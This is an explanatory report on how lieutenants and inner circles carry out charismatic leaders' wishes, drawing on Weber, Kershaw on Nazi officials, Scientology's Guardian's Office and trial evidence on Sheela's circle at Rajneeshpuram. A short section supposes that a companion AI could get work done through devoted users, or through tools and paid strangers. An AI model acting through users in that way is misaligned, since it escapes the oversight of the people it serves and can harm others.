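# Lieutenants and inner circles that turn charismatic leaders' wishes into operations, and whether companion AI has an equivalent

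## What an inner circle does for a charismatic leader

Followers obey a charismatic leader mainly because they believe the leader has exceptional gifts or a mission, rather than because of office or law. Such leaders have founded religions, political movements and communes, and some have headed organisations whose members committed serious crimes. An inner circle, a small group of lieutenants with regular access to the leader, usually ran these organisations day to day. A lieutenant here means a trusted subordinate who speaks or acts for the leader and directs other followers.

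Courts and historians often find the lieutenants' part in the crimes much easier to establish than the leader's. In 1985 members of Rajneeshpuram, a commune in Oregon, plotted to murder the chief federal prosecutor for the state. In *United States v. Croft*, Judge Canby (1997) wrote that Ma Anand Sheela, secretary to the Indian mystic Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, was responsible for transmitting and executing his orders, and that she told a meeting of commune officials that the prosecutor had to be killed. All seven people indicted for the plot were convicted, according to the Department of Justice's *Catherine Jane Stubbs Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Kill U.S. Attorney* (2005). Rajneesh had died before the indictment, so his absence from it is weak evidence either way. He had publicly blamed Sheela and said that he knew nothing. In The Conversation's *I did research at Rajneeshpuram and here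 is what I learned*, a sociologist who visited the commune ten times recalled that most devotees doubted this.

Scientology is a close parallel. During the 1970s its Guardian's Office, which handled intelligence and legal affairs, burgled federal offices in Washington. Prosecutors and defendants agreed in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulation of Evidence* (signed in 1979, posted online in 2023) that the founder, L. Ron Hubbard, was "overall supervisor" of that office. The grand jury named him as a conspirator but did not indict him, though his wife went to prison. FBI agents seized 48,000 documents, but the Los Angeles Times' *Burglaries and Lies Paved a Path to Prison* (1990) reported that they contained no direct link between Hubbard and the crimes, which he said he knew nothing about.

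This pattern can arise when the leader gives an order and the organisation conceals the leader's role, or when lieutenants act on their own idea of what the leader would like. Either case can leave the same records, so it helps to be exact about what lieutenants do and how a leader's wishes reach them. Being exact also helps with the newer question of whether a chatbot could get anything done through its devoted users.

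### Weber on charisma and its staff

The idea of charismatic authority comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, who classified authority by why people treat it as legitimate. Legal authority depends on rules, and people obey whoever holds office under them. Traditional authority depends on custom. Charismatic authority depends on devotion to one person. In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber said that people obey such a leader "because they believe in him".

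Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defines charisma as a quality that leads others to treat a person as having superhuman or at least exceptional powers. The definition depends on how followers regard the leader, not on whether the leader really has those powers, so Weber puts shamans, war heroes and possible swindlers in one category. He adds that followers experience their recognition of the leader as a duty, and that the leader sees a follower who withholds it as failing an obligation.

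Charismatic authority is fragile. Weber thought that a leader who goes without success for long, and above all one who fails to benefit the followers, will probably lose it. A scandal may leave a prophet with no authority at all, whereas an elected official would still hold office the next day. Charismatic leaders and those who believe in them therefore have an unusually strong reason to keep the leader's name away from failures and dirty work. The historian Kershaw, in *Working Towards the Führer*, traced part of Hitler's aloofness from daily government to this need.

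Weber also held that directing a large number of people "normally (not always)" takes a staff, a reliable group that carries out the leader's general policy and specific commands. A head of household manages without one, and Weber thought a desert chief could conceivably collect tolls from passing caravans by himself. But a leader with thousands of followers cannot talk to each of them.

A charismatic leader chooses his staff for their devotion or gifts. In Weber's account (*Economy and Society*, 1978), they are not appointed, dismissed or promoted, and they have no salary, defined area of responsibility or formal rules. They live on donations, often communally with the leader, who steps in case by case when he thinks somebody is not up to a task. A bureaucratic official, by contrast, has duties fixed by regulation and strict limits on the force he may use, works from written files, draws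 a salary according to rank, and owes loyalty to the purpose of the office rather than to a person. Weber thought bureaucracy was the exception in history, and that most rulers, including those of large empires, ran their most important business through personal trustees and table-companions whose powers nobody had precisely defined.

An official can refuse a request for covert work because it lies outside the job or breaks a rule, but a disciple has no job description or rulebook to cite, so refusing means doubting the leader.

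Weber warned that pure examples of his types hardly ever occur, and the Guardian's Office illustrates this. Its staff were believers, but they worked in five bureaus with a strict chain of command, standard forms and an elaborate filing system. So his account is better at explaining why such a staff obeys than how it organizes its work.

Devotion to a leader can spread widely without any contact. Most of the men whom the sociologist in The Conversation interviewed at Rajneeshpuram felt that they had a personal relationship with Rajneesh, even if they had never met him. But only a few people can be in the room with a leader, and everybody else learns from them what the leader wants. An inner circle's power comes largely from that position, and ordinary followers cannot easily check whether a message really came from the leader.

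### The operational layer

In this report, the "operational layer" means the people and routines that turn a leader's wish into action. It has seven functions, all of which appear in the following invented example. Suppose the founder of a religious community remarks over supper that the farm next door would make a lovely school, and that it is a pity the old farmer will not sell.

1. Interpreting the wish. The founder's secretary takes the remark to mean that the community must have the farm by spring. The founder may have meant exactly that, or may have been making conversation.
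2. Planning. She reckons that the farmer will give up if the county closes his well, and that a few false reports of contamination would be enough.
3. Recruiting and assigning people. She picks a member who once worked in a water laboratory and another who has a job in the county office.
4. Supplying money and equipment. The treasurer takes $3,000 out of the building fund for sample bottles, a used car and a post-office box.
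5. Keeping secrets. Four people know what the reports are for. Several others help to collect samples and believe that they are doing a water survey.
6. Reporting results. The member in the county office tells the secretary every week how the complaint is going. In March she tells the founder that the farm is up for sale.
7. Shielding the leader. The founder's name is on none of the paperwork. If the police come, the secretary will say that the whole thing was her idea.

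Keeping secrets and shielding the leader are separate jobs. Secrecy is meant to stop outsiders from discovering an act, while shielding lets the leader plausibly deny knowing of it or ordering it once they have discovered it.

Lieutenants also control most of the information that reaches a leader, which determines what the leader can know. The secretary tells the founder the result but not the method, so the founder never has occasion to object to the false reports and can later say truthfully that nobody mentioned them. The founder might have been appalled, or might have understood what was happening and preferred not to ask.

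The list describes kinds of work rather than positions, so one energetic lieutenant may do five of the seven jobs, and a member may do one without realising it. Not every job requires a believer; for example, the secretary could have hired a stranger to drive the car.

### How a wish travels

The founder's wish could have reached the secretary in three ways.

With an explicit order, the founder states the act, such as sending the county false reports about the well, and the secretary settles only the details. With an open-ended order, the founder names the result, such as getting the farm, and leaves the means to the secretary. With an anticipated wish, the founder gives no instruction. The secretary acts because she presumes that the founder wants the farm, as in the story above, where she had only a sigh over supper to go on.

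Real organisations provide examples of each, though often from further down the hierarchy. The excerpts from the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulation of Evidence* posted in 2020 include an explicit order from 1974, in which an officer of the Guardian's Office told a subordinate to recruit a loyal Scientologist who would take a job at the federal tax service and remove documents. The head of the office's daily operations gave an open-ended instruction in November 1973, when she wanted Interpol's files on Hubbard and wrote to her American deputy, "I leave you to work out how". In the best-known study of anticipated wishes, Kershaw found that officials of the Nazi state competed to act on aims that Hitler had stated only vaguely.

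A lieutenant who has only guessed at the leader's wish may pass it down as an explicit order, and the person who carries it out will then sincerely testify that the leader commanded it. This is one reason to ask which part of the chain of command a witness saw firsthand when they testify about orders.

The three differ in the evidence they leave. Evidence of an explicit order includes a note, a recording or a first-hand witness to the instruction, and a detailed match between what the leader said and what the followers did. An open-ended order leaves an instruction that names a goal, followed by plans that subordinates drafted themselves and perhaps sent up for approval. An anticipated wish is the hardest to identify because its main sign is the absence of an instruction, which is also what successful shielding produces. A missing document may mean that nobody gave an order, that somebody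 gave it aloud, or that somebody destroyed the paper.

Messages that lieutenants sent each other before anyone expected a trial are better evidence of whether the leader ordered an act than their later explanations. An order is less likely if they hid the plan from the leader as carefully as from the police, and more likely if they waited for the leader's decision before each step. The leader's reaction to the news is also some evidence, but approving of an act afterwards does not prove that the leader ordered it.

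Lieutenants' testimony needs particular care because those facing prison have a reason to blame the leader, while those who still believe have a reason to take all the blame themselves. Prosecutors add further incentives. Canby recorded that all five government witnesses in the Rajneeshpuram murder case had agreed to testify in return for lenient treatment. Such deals do not prove that the witnesses lied, and a jury convicted on their evidence, but they give independent documents extra weight.

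### What a companion AI is

A companion AI is a chatbot with which a user has a friendship, romance or other emotional relationship, whether or not its maker built it for that. Some services, such as Replika, sell companionship, but many people now form these relationships with general-purpose chatbots. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026), a study of such users, draws on 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum, 43 survey responses and 13 interviews. The forum, for people with romantic AI partners, had more than 75,000 members, most of them attached to a character in ChatGPT. The survey and interview samples are small, and the researchers did not claim that the survey was representative, but the study gives a fair idea of how these relationships work.

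Weber wrote about human beings, but he defined charisma by how followers regard the leader, and some users regard a chatbot with devotion, so his definition can apply to chatbots. The idea of a leader's wish can apply too, because a user can anticipate a chatbot's wish just by presuming that it wants something. Neither that presumption nor text in which the chatbot asks for something shows whether it wants anything.

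In other respects, a companion AI's situation looks very different from a commune's. One model serves a huge number of people at once, in separate conversations. The software computes each reply from the text of that conversation and any notes the service has saved about that user, so usually nothing passes from one user's conversation to another's. Rajneesh, by contrast, could hear from Sheela on Monday what a follower had done on Sunday. Most users also do not know one another, although forums like the one Lee and colleagues studied are an exception.

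The users also aren't devoted to the same figure. Each is attached to a persona, a character the chatbot presents to that user, with its own name, manner and shared history. The user partly writes this persona, whereas a charismatic leader's followers can't normally rewrite the leader. The people whom Lee and colleagues studied gave their companions instructions on how to behave, and some rebuilt a companion on another company's model when an update changed its personality. A company can also alter or withdraw the underlying model, which participants found more disruptive than anything their friends or the public said about them.

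So a companion AI can apparently have devotion without an inner circle. There are three possibilities for who or what would do a lieutenant's work for it, and the right one may vary among the seven functions. The companion may lack an operational layer, in which case its users' attachment stays scattered and private. A few devoted users, meaning people attached strongly enough to spend effort, money or reputation on its behalf, may supply that layer. Or the companion may need no devoted people, because an agentic companion, with lasting memory, scheduled activity and tools, can do part of the work through software and pay strangers to do the rest.

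## How followers come to act on wishes that were never ordered

In a 1993 study, Kershaw tried to explain why Nazi policy kept becoming more extreme even though Hitler left most of the daily work of government to others. He concluded that officials competing to please Hitler made policy more extreme by acting on what they thought he wanted, often before he had decided anything. Kershaw called this "working towards the Führer", a phrase from a Nazi official's 1934 speech.

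### Kershaw's argument

The argument begins with Hitler's remoteness. After 1933 he signed the laws that officials put in front of him but wrote almost nothing himself. Kershaw knew of only one major policy document that Hitler composed in twelve years of rule, a 1936 memorandum on the economy. Hitler at first gave copies to just two people, and the economics minister was not one of them. The cabinet had stopped meeting by early 1938. That October Hans Lammers, the official who linked Hitler with the ministries, begged an adjutant for an appointment with Hitler because urgent business had been piling up since early September. Another adjutant recalled that Hitler thought many problems sorted themselves out if nobody interfered.

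Hitler's aims were also vague. He promised national rebirth through racial purity and conquest, which gave officials a general direction but no particular measures. Several agencies usually had a claim to the same task, and Hitler tended not to take sides until one of them had won, partly because backing a loser could have weakened his followers' belief that he was infallible. An official's standing depended more on Hitler's favour than on his office, so rivals competed to offer Hitler things he would like. In a passage from his later biography, reproduced in University of Oregon teaching material, Kershaw wrote that the way to get ahead was to anticipate Hitler's will "without waiting for directives".

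Subordinates therefore devised their own measures and justified them in Hitler's name. If a measure went well, Hitler often approved it afterwards. The journalist Neal Ascherson, in *Hopping in His Matchbox*, described how Hitler would watch a policy emerge from a subordinate and then adopt it as his own irrevocable decision. Other officials could see who had got ahead and how, which encouraged them to go further.

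Kershaw identified three functions that Hitler served in this process. As unifier, he stood for an idea loose enough to hold together quarrelling Nazi factions and many conservatives who were not Nazis. As activator, he gave people a reason to take the initiative, including doctors, lawyers and businessmen with long-standing ambitions. As enabler, he implicitly backed anyone whose actions, however cruel, seemed to serve his aims. Kershaw thought enabling was perhaps the most important. Shortly before Hitler took power, for example, the German doctors' association was proposing a law on voluntary sterilisation. By July 1933, supporters of eugenics had a law that did not require consent.

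Some people worked towards Hitler for private reasons rather than out of belief in him. Kershaw counted among them shopkeepers who cast doubt on a competitor's "Aryan" ancestry and citizens who denounced neighbours to the secret police to settle scores. They still helped to bring about what Hitler wanted.

Stalin ran the Soviet Union in almost the opposite way. He sent a stream of letters and directives, chaired the important committees and tried to concentrate all decisions in the Politburo, the party's top committee. He had risen through the party machine, and a rival could in principle challenge him in the name of Marxist-Leninist doctrine, which did not depend on him. Nazism had no doctrine separate from Hitler, so it was hard to contradict anyone who plausibly claimed to be carrying out his will. Kershaw admitted that he had an imperfect grasp of recent work on Stalin. He took much of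 his account of Stalin from other historians' unpublished papers, so the comparison is more useful for what it shows about Hitler.

### Willikens, Forster and Greiser

The phrase comes from a speech by Werner Willikens, a state secretary responsible for food and agriculture. On 21 February 1934 he told agriculture officials that Hitler could hardly order from above everything he meant to achieve. In the translation Kershaw used, Willikens said that "it is the duty of everybody to try to work towards the Führer". He added that people who made mistakes would notice soon enough, and that those who got it right might one day suddenly receive legal confirmation of their work.

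Willikens's speech is good evidence because it was a routine address to colleagues, and he had no reason to shift blame. But he was urging his listeners to act without waiting for instructions, and he complained that many officials still waited. One speech cannot show how common the practice was, so the case that it was common rests on what officials did elsewhere.

In occupied Poland, Hitler gave two rival regional party bosses the same open-ended order. Albert Forster governed Danzig-West Prussia and Arthur Greiser governed the Warthegau, both territories that Germany had annexed. Hitler said he asked only that his governors in the east be able to report, after ten years, that their territories were completely German. According to Mosher's *‘Germanization’ in Occupied Poland*, Hitler also promised to ask no questions about their methods.

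Greiser evicted about 700,000 Poles and reduced others to forced labour. Forster deported far fewer and instead made Poles accept German citizenship. *Local Authority and the SS State* (Levine, 1969) cites an official report that commissions in Forster's region examined 1.2 million people and rejected only 300,000. Greiser and Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, both complained to Hitler that Forster was ignoring Nazi racial theory. Hitler told them to settle it among themselves.

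Kershaw called this rivalry a competition in brutality, though he noted that Hitler allegedly did not want one. The description suits Greiser better than Forster. Both men committed mass murder, but Forster found he could make a territory German largely by reclassifying the Poles who lived there. Competition for a leader's favour encourages people to do whatever they expect will earn them credit, and they may disagree about what that is.

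Kershaw's article also describes a proposal Greiser made to Himmler in May 1942. Greiser told Himmler that the killing of about 100,000 Jews in the Warthegau would be complete within two or three months, and proposed that the same unit then kill Poles with incurable tuberculosis, perhaps 35,000 people. In November Kurt Blome, a senior party health official, objected that secrecy would be impossible and that Hitler himself ought to decide. Greiser replied that he saw no need to ask Hitler again, because in their last conversation about the Jews Hitler had told him to proceed according to his "own judgement".

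Greiser was stretching a permission for one group of victims to cover another, which fits the idea of Hitler as enabler. But the rest of the correspondence shows more supervision than that one reply suggests. In his May letter, translated in Holocaust Controversies' *Mass Killing Unit of Warthegau* (2017), Greiser wrote that Himmler had already approved the killing of the Jews, in agreement with the security chief Reinhard Heydrich. He also asked Himmler's permission before acting against the Poles. According to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Himmler's office answered that the final decision would rest with Hitler. In the tribunal's *Extract from the Closing Brief against Defendant Blome*, the prosecution dated Himmler's consent in principle to 27 June. On 3 December Himmler dropped the plan, citing Blome's misgivings.

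Greiser thought of the plan himself, but he asked first and his superior eventually stopped him. Blome managed this with a letter warning about foreign propaganda and unrest, and he sent a copy to Hitler's aide Martin Bormann. In testimony that the Harvard Law School Nuremberg Trials Project has published, he explained that he left out moral objections because they would have failed with such men. Blome was on trial and had a strong motive to say this, but the Nuernberg Military Tribunal found that his explanation raised a reasonable doubt about his guilt. An appeal to the leader's interests can apparently restrain subordinates as well as spur them on.

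### How much Hitler directed

Historians have long argued over how far Hitler planned and directed Nazi crimes. Intentionalists stress his own aims and decisions, while functionalists stress the competition among his agencies. An intentionalist can object that Kershaw attributes to subordinates what Hitler had wanted and prepared from the start. *The Role of Hitler in the “Final Solution”*, Yad Vashem's review of Kershaw's biography, credits his concept with offering a way out of this dispute, since subordinates can take the initiative because the leader's wishes are strong and well known.

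Kershaw called Hitler the linchpin of the regime and noted that Hitler laid down brutal guidelines for the occupation of Poland and the invasion of the Soviet Union. He also accepted newer research showing that Hitler intervened in civilian affairs much more than historians had once believed. Hitler usually intervened because one of the few leaders with regular access to him had raised a subject and given him a one-sided account of it. On this evidence, an inner circle can influence a leader's decisions as well as carry them out.

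The initiative for the pogrom of 9 November 1938 is hard to assign to one level of the Nazi hierarchy. That night Nazis across Germany burned synagogues, wrecked Jewish shops and killed Jews, supposedly in spontaneous anger at the death of a German diplomat whom a young Jew had shot in Paris. The propaganda minister, Goebbels, wrote in *Joseph Goebbels, diary entries after the Kristallnacht* that he had raised the matter with Hitler at a party reception in Munich. Hitler decided that the demonstrations should continue and that the police should withdraw. Kershaw therefore wrote that Goebbels instigated the pogrom and Hitler expressly approved it.

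The party's own court investigated what happened next, and its chief judge sent the secret findings to Hermann Göring, another of Hitler's senior ministers. According to *Report about the events and judicial proceedings* (Buch, 1939), Goebbels told the party leaders in Munich that Hitler did not want the party to organise demonstrations or to discourage spontaneous ones. The leaders took this to mean that the party should organise demonstrations but hide its role. Many telephoned instructions home at once, well before the first written orders went out.

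Goebbels's message became more violent as subordinates passed it on. Some concluded from badly phrased telephone calls that Jewish blood now had to flow. EHRI's *Pogrom Night*, an archive's description of a party court judgement, concerns two stormtroopers who murdered three people near Bremen and said their superiors had ordered it. The court accepted that they had received a clear order, so Goebbels's hint had apparently become a command by the time it reached them.

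Buch's court expelled members for theft and sexual crimes, but it asked Hitler to quash the criminal cases against men who had killed Jews. Two who had killed contrary to orders received a warning and a three-year ban from public office. The court reasoned that the killers had carried out "the vaguely expressed and correctly understood will of the leaders". It pointed out that Goebbels had dismissed news of the first known killing at about two in the morning, when a further order could still have prevented most of the others.

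The judges wanted to protect party members, so their generous view of the killers' motives deserves little trust. Their account of how the orders travelled is more credible, because they wrote it in secret and it contradicted the party's public story. It describes a lieutenant's suggestion, a decision by the leader, a hint to the party leaders and explicit orders further down, all in one night. This sequence is compatible with Kershaw's theory, which allows for the leader's approval before an act as well as after it, but it does not support the idea that Hitler only found out later what his followers had done for him.

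The theory also cannot establish that nobody ordered a particular crime, since that depends on the documents and witnesses in each case. It does little to excuse the leader either, because a leader who keeps rewarding crimes he did not order helps to cause the next one.

### Why a leader may prefer to be vague

Economists describe many working relationships with a principal–agent model, in which a principal relies on an agent who knows more about the job and whom the principal cannot always watch. An owner who lives abroad, for example, may judge a shop manager by the takings. Judging by results is cheaper than supervision and lets the manager use local knowledge, so there are ordinary, innocent reasons to give open-ended orders. But it also gives the manager an incentive to use any method that raises the takings, including cheating customers, unless the owner finds out and objects.

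A leader who may have to answer to a court, or whose followers believe that he cannot err, may well be worse off for seeing more, although in the simplest version of the model the principal never is. If he sees less, he can take credit for a success and disown a failure, like the founder who never heard about the false reports. Ascherson notes that after the pogrom many Germans said Hitler surely had not intended it. They could stay loyal to Hitler by blaming the party for what they disliked.

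Buch's court explained that before the Nazis took power, the party's leaders had often only hinted at what they wanted, especially when it was illegal, so that the government could not trace an action to the party. Experienced members had learned to read more into an order than it literally contained. The judges now wanted the habit to end. They observed that when every synagogue burns on the same night, the public knows who organised it. They also worried that soldiers who have to guess whether an order is meant literally will at some point guess wrong when it is.

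A leader's vagueness may not be calculated. Kershaw found no sustained policy of divide and rule behind the disorder of Hitler's government, and thought the disorder came partly from Hitler's dislike of administration. A leader may also be vague because he has not made up his mind. In either case, his lieutenants have to guess what he wants.

### An illustration of escalation

In this invented example, a group's actions become more severe without anyone planning it. The leader of a small movement complains that the local newspaper is unfair to her. Her three lieutenants, Anna, Boris and Clara, all want the seat next to her at dinner. Their options, from least to most severe, are complaint letters (1), an advertisers' boycott (2), following the newspaper's staff (3), planting a member in its office (4), burglary (5) and arson (6).

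In each round, Anna proposes something as severe as the last action that won the seat, starting with letters. Boris goes one step further than Anna, and Clara goes two. The leader gives the seat to whoever carried out the most severe action that succeeded, and says she is shocked by any action that failed.

| Round | Anna | Boris | Clara | Who succeeds | Severity rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
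| 1 | Letters (1) | Boycott (2) | Following the editor (3) | Anna and Clara | 3 |
| 2 | Following a reporter (3) | Planting a member (4) | Burglary (5) | Anna and Boris | 4 |
| 3 | Planting another member (4) | Burglary (5) | Arson (6) | Boris | 5 |

In round two, the police catch Clara's burglar, and the leader condemns the burglary. In round three, Boris's burglar escapes with the editor's files, and Boris gets the seat. In round four, Anna will suggest burglary as the cautious option. The leader has never proposed anything, and she can truthfully say that she condemned the first burglary.

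Suppose each action succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. If Clara succeeds, which has probability *p*, the starting point rises by two steps. If she fails and Boris succeeds, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), it rises by one step. The average rise per round is 2*p* + *p*(1 − *p*), which is 1.25 steps if half of all actions succeed and 0.56 even if only a fifth do.

This result depends heavily on what the leader rewards. If she instead gave the seat to the lieutenant with the mildest successful action, the average rise when *p* is one half would drop from 1.25 steps to 0.5. It would stay above zero because no lieutenant in the example proposes anything milder than the last action she rewarded. The example also assumes that the lieutenants want a prize only one of them can have, can see who wins it, and can try again if they fail.

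Failure also has no lasting effect in the example, because the leader's denials work. If the starting point instead fell by one step whenever Boris and Clara both failed, the average change would be 5*p* − 2*p*² − 1, which is negative when *p* is below about 0.22. Escalation would therefore reverse if bold actions usually failed and the group became more cautious after failures.

A leader could stop the process at any level by punishing a method even when it worked. The party court did roughly the opposite after the pogrom, when it lightly punished men who had killed contrary to orders. A superior could also stop the process with a veto, as Himmler eventually did with Greiser's plan, and members could stop it by refusing to carry out what the lieutenants proposed.

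### What the theory needs from a leader

Followers can behave as Kershaw described only if the leader has a recognisable aim. The aim can be vague about means, but it should be clear enough that followers who have not consulted each other make similar guesses about what the leader would welcome. Forster and Greiser agreed that Hitler wanted their territories to be German, though they disagreed about almost everything else.

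The leader also needs the power to reward, and followers must be able to see who gets the rewards. A reward might be a promotion, a new law or a seat at dinner, and a lieutenant can hand it out on the leader's behalf. News of what a follower has done must therefore reach the leader or someone who can credibly act for the leader. If followers share an aim but nobody can reward them, some may still act out of love or duty, but Kershaw's theory gives no reason to expect them to try to outdo each other. If there are rewards but no recognisable aim, followers may compete just as fiercely, but they will work toward different goals.

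## Trial evidence on Ma Anand Sheela's circle at Rajneeshpuram

At Rajneeshpuram, Rajneesh's messages to his followers went through his secretary, Sheela, and most of the news he received about them probably did too. The commune grew to about 4,000 residents. Canby described a hierarchy in which the department coordinators, a small group of trusted disciples, ranked below Rajneesh and Sheela. Sally-Anne Croft was the commune's second-in-command and looked after its money. Susan Hagan ran construction, heavy equipment and the security force. David Knapp was the mayor.

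Ava Avalos, a disciple in her twenties, worked for several of these people and later testified against Croft and Hagan. Epstein Exposed's *Criminal trial testimony* (2011), a transcript of her evidence in an online document archive, describes in unusual detail how the circle worked. She said the coordinators met every week at Sheela's house, where Sheela told them what was coming up and what to do, and they then told their departments.

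Avalos's first job at the commune was answering Rajneesh's mail. Disciples all over the world wrote to Rajneesh for spiritual advice. A typist would read each letter, write a few lines of advice and add a suitable quotation from Rajneesh's talks, and Sheela would sign on his behalf. A disciple could therefore follow advice that Rajneesh had never seen.

### Why Rajneesh's silence gave Sheela power

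According to The New Republic's *Bhagwan’s Final Year*, Rajneesh kept a vow of public silence for three and a half years, until the end of October 1984. During that time, most residents could learn what he wanted only from Sheela. The Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Aide to Indian Guru Pleads Guilty to Charges* reported that his silence gave her near-dictatorial power over the commune's business.

Avalos testified that Sheela visited Rajneesh every evening to discuss commune business and ask what he wanted done, but that two deputies, Croft and Vidya, could go in her place. Vidya was president of the commune's business corporation and ran its legal department. Oregon Historical Society (2002) therefore slightly overstates the case in calling Sheela the only person who regularly conversed with Rajneesh. Sheela worried that he might tell one of the three something he had not told the others, so she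 insisted that they always share what he said so he could not use one against another. Their agreement was meant to prevent the kind of competition for the leader's favour that existed among Hitler's lieutenants.

Taking initiative could be risky for people lower in the hierarchy. When Avalos told an unhappy resident that she should leave if she didn't like the commune, Vidya accused Avalos of being on a power trip and sent her back to the typing pool. A prosecutor reminded the jury that when Richard Langford, the security force's weapons expert, was asked what he did of his own accord, he said he ran everything past "the moms", as disciples called the senior women. Sheela's subordinates seem to have waited for instructions, unlike the officials Kershaw describes, who got ahead by acting without them.

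The commune's leaders also rewarded members. In July 1983 a bomb exploded in the commune's hotel in Portland. Avalos, who was managing the hotel, got everyone out. Vidya and Sheela praised her, and she received a watch from Rajneesh with a message that he was very proud of her, which she considered a rare honour. Given how the commune answered his mail, she could hardly have known whether the gift and message were his idea.

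After the bombing, Sheela doubled the security force and picked 24 people she considered strong enough to protect Rajneesh with their lives. They trained with guns and took turns in a watchtower behind his house. The 24 included Sheela, Croft, Hagan, Vidya and Avalos, so the people who ran the commune also served as his armed guards. The shifts kept them up at all hours, and Avalos said that by the summer of 1985 she was sleeping about four hours a night.

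Rajneesh's silence explains the events of 1984 better than those of 1985. After breaking it, he spoke mainly to a small group of disciples, and in July 1985 he held a press conference and appeared on national television. Palmer (1988), in *Charisma and Abdication*, interpreted the phases of his career as different strategies for dealing with the institutions that grew up around him. If his withdrawal was a strategy, Sheela's power depended on a choice he could reverse at any time.

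### The 1984 election and the wiretapping

Members of Sheela's circle tried to take over Wasco County before any of them planned a murder. They had already tried the same thing on a smaller scale in Antelope, a nearby town of about 40 people. Sheela told about 60 disciples to move there in 1982 so that they could win the council election. According to Pacific University's *Takeovers, Poisonings and the 1984 Election*, the commune's leaders turned to the county after losing a legal fight over Rajneeshpuram's status as a city. Two seats on the county's governing commission were up for election in November 1984.

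Sheela and several other leaders planned to bring in new voters and keep hostile ones at home. To gain voters, the commune bussed in about 3,000 homeless people from across the country under a programme called Share-A-Home. Usborne, in *Strange days when the guru came to town*, reported that the commune secretly sedated them and housed them in dormitories that locked from the outside. Avalos testified that she had known about the sedation.

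For the second part, members contaminated food in restaurants in The Dalles, the county seat, in September and October, making 751 people ill. Nobody died. This was a trial run for election day, when they meant to make far more people too sick to vote. Sheela's deputy for this work was Ma Anand Puja, a nurse who led the commune's medical corporation. Avalos worked under Puja at the time and later admitted to the jury that she had taken part.

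Few people knew the whole plan. According to Oxford University Press (2009), probably no more than a dozen leaders were fully aware of the poisonings. Epstein Exposed's *Grand jury testimony* (2011), an official summary of 72 witnesses who appeared before a county grand jury in 1985 and 1986, fits this estimate. Twenty-three gave no evidence of substance, nearly all because they asked for a lawyer or invoked their right not to incriminate themselves. About a dozen more described life at the commune but no crimes. Others had noticed fragments of the plan. A photocopying clerk had seen a colleague copying a book about how to kill, and a paralegal had heard Jane Stork, one of Sheela's close associates, say how much she would like to see the county planning office burn down, which someone set on fire in January 1985. The summary is weaker evidence of ignorance than it appears, because the witnesses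 who declined to answer may have known a great deal.

The election plan failed. Officials and watchdog groups challenged the registration of the homeless voters. The commune then withdrew its candidates, cancelled the poisoning planned for election day, and left hundreds of the homeless people in Portland and The Dalles. But the authorities took months to trace the outbreak to the commune. When a congressman indirectly accused the commune in February 1985, an Associated Press report ridiculed his speech. Sheela and her colleagues therefore had little reason to think covert crime was too dangerous.

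In 1986 Sheela admitted that she had created an electronic eavesdropping system at Rajneeshpuram. Puja and Phyllis Caldwell, a lower-ranking member, both received probation for wiretapping. Hinduism Today's *Sheela Defects to Europe* (1985) reported Rajneesh's claim that the system covered his own room and every telephone call in and out. If so, Sheela controlled what the residents heard from Rajneesh and could also hear what anyone else told him.

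### The plot against Charles Turner

The murder plot began after a lawsuit. In May 1985 a Portland jury awarded $1.7 million to Helen Byron, a former member who had sued to recover money she said she had lent. Sheela maintained that it was a gift. Avalos, who was with Sheela in a Portland hotel room after the verdict, testified that Sheela said the commune would never get a fair trial in Oregon and would have to take the law into its own hands. Sheela also asked Avalos and another disciple to support her opinion when they got home, so that everyone else would agree.

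Charles Turner, the US Attorney for Oregon, posed a greater danger than Byron's private claim. He was directing a grand jury investigation of wiretapping and of hundreds of sham marriages between foreign and American disciples. The Department of Justice noted that the investigation could have led to Rajneesh's prosecution and deportation. Avalos said the disciples had put all their money, time and energy into a commune that could not exist without Rajneesh. A colleague told her that killing Turner would interrupt the investigation and give them more time.

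A day or two after the verdict, Sheela called a group of her closest subordinates to her bedroom. According to Avalos, she told them to leave any morality at the door and said they would have to start killing people. She named Turner as one of the enemies. Hagan then took over. Witnesses recalled Hagan saying that she would run the meeting to show that Sheela was not forcing them, and that "everyone is taking responsibility on their own".

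Hagan's speech shielded Sheela rather than Rajneesh, because it turned her proposal into the group's free choice. It also made refusal harder, since anyone who disagreed now had to say so in front of friends and superiors. At a further meeting, Hagan counted who was in and who was out. Some people objected. Avalos named several, and said that one told the group she could not kill anybody but would support the others. Sheela asked two of the objectors to leave the room.

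Sheela assigned the work over several meetings. She named a "hit team" of five, including Avalos, Hagan and Stork, and told them to pass their ordinary jobs to others. Croft was to provide money for guns and false passports. Sheela promised the team cash and open plane tickets in case they had to leave the country. Stork volunteered to be the killer, although Hagan later settled a dispute over who would pull the trigger.

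Stork and Caldwell travelled to Texas and New Mexico and bought handguns. Avalos and another disciple searched for Turner's home and watched it and the courthouse where he worked. They used a flat in Portland to change out of the red clothes that identified disciples. When they found the house, they telephoned the commune to report it. Vidya, the commune's president, asked to come and see the house. This surprised Avalos, because the leaders who assigned such tasks did not normally go along, and she worried that somebody would catch Vidya driving around Turner's neighbourhood.

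The plotters were not very competent. Avalos's surveillance partner was eager to shoot Turner near the courthouse, although as far as Avalos knew she had never practised with a gun. Avalos thought the idea absurd. The plot fell apart during the summer without any attempt on Turner's life, and one of the conspirators threw the guns into a lake. Sheela told her inner group that she was no longer willing to go to prison for Rajneesh and began talking about moving to Europe. She left in mid-September with other leaders (15, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Top Disciple Calls Guru a Liar*).

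The legal cases took twenty years. In July 1986 Sheela pleaded guilty to the restaurant poisonings, the wiretapping, immigration fraud, the planning-office fire, an assault on two county officials and the attempted murder of Rajneesh's doctor. Her longest sentences were 20 years, but she left prison in December 1988. Prosecutors handled the Turner plot as a separate case and indicted no one for it until 1990. The table lists the main participants whose roles Canby, Avalos and the Department of Justice described.

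| Person | Position at the commune | Part in the plot, according to prosecutors or witnesses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma Anand Sheela | Rajneesh's secretary | Proposed the killing and chose the team | Swiss conviction in 1999 for acts preparatory to murder |
| Sally-Anne Croft | Head of finance | Supplied money | Five years in prison |
| Susan Hagan | Head of construction and security | Ran the first meeting and joined the team | Five years in prison |
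| Jane Stork | Treasurer of the religious organisation | Bought guns and volunteered to shoot | Guilty plea in 2005 |
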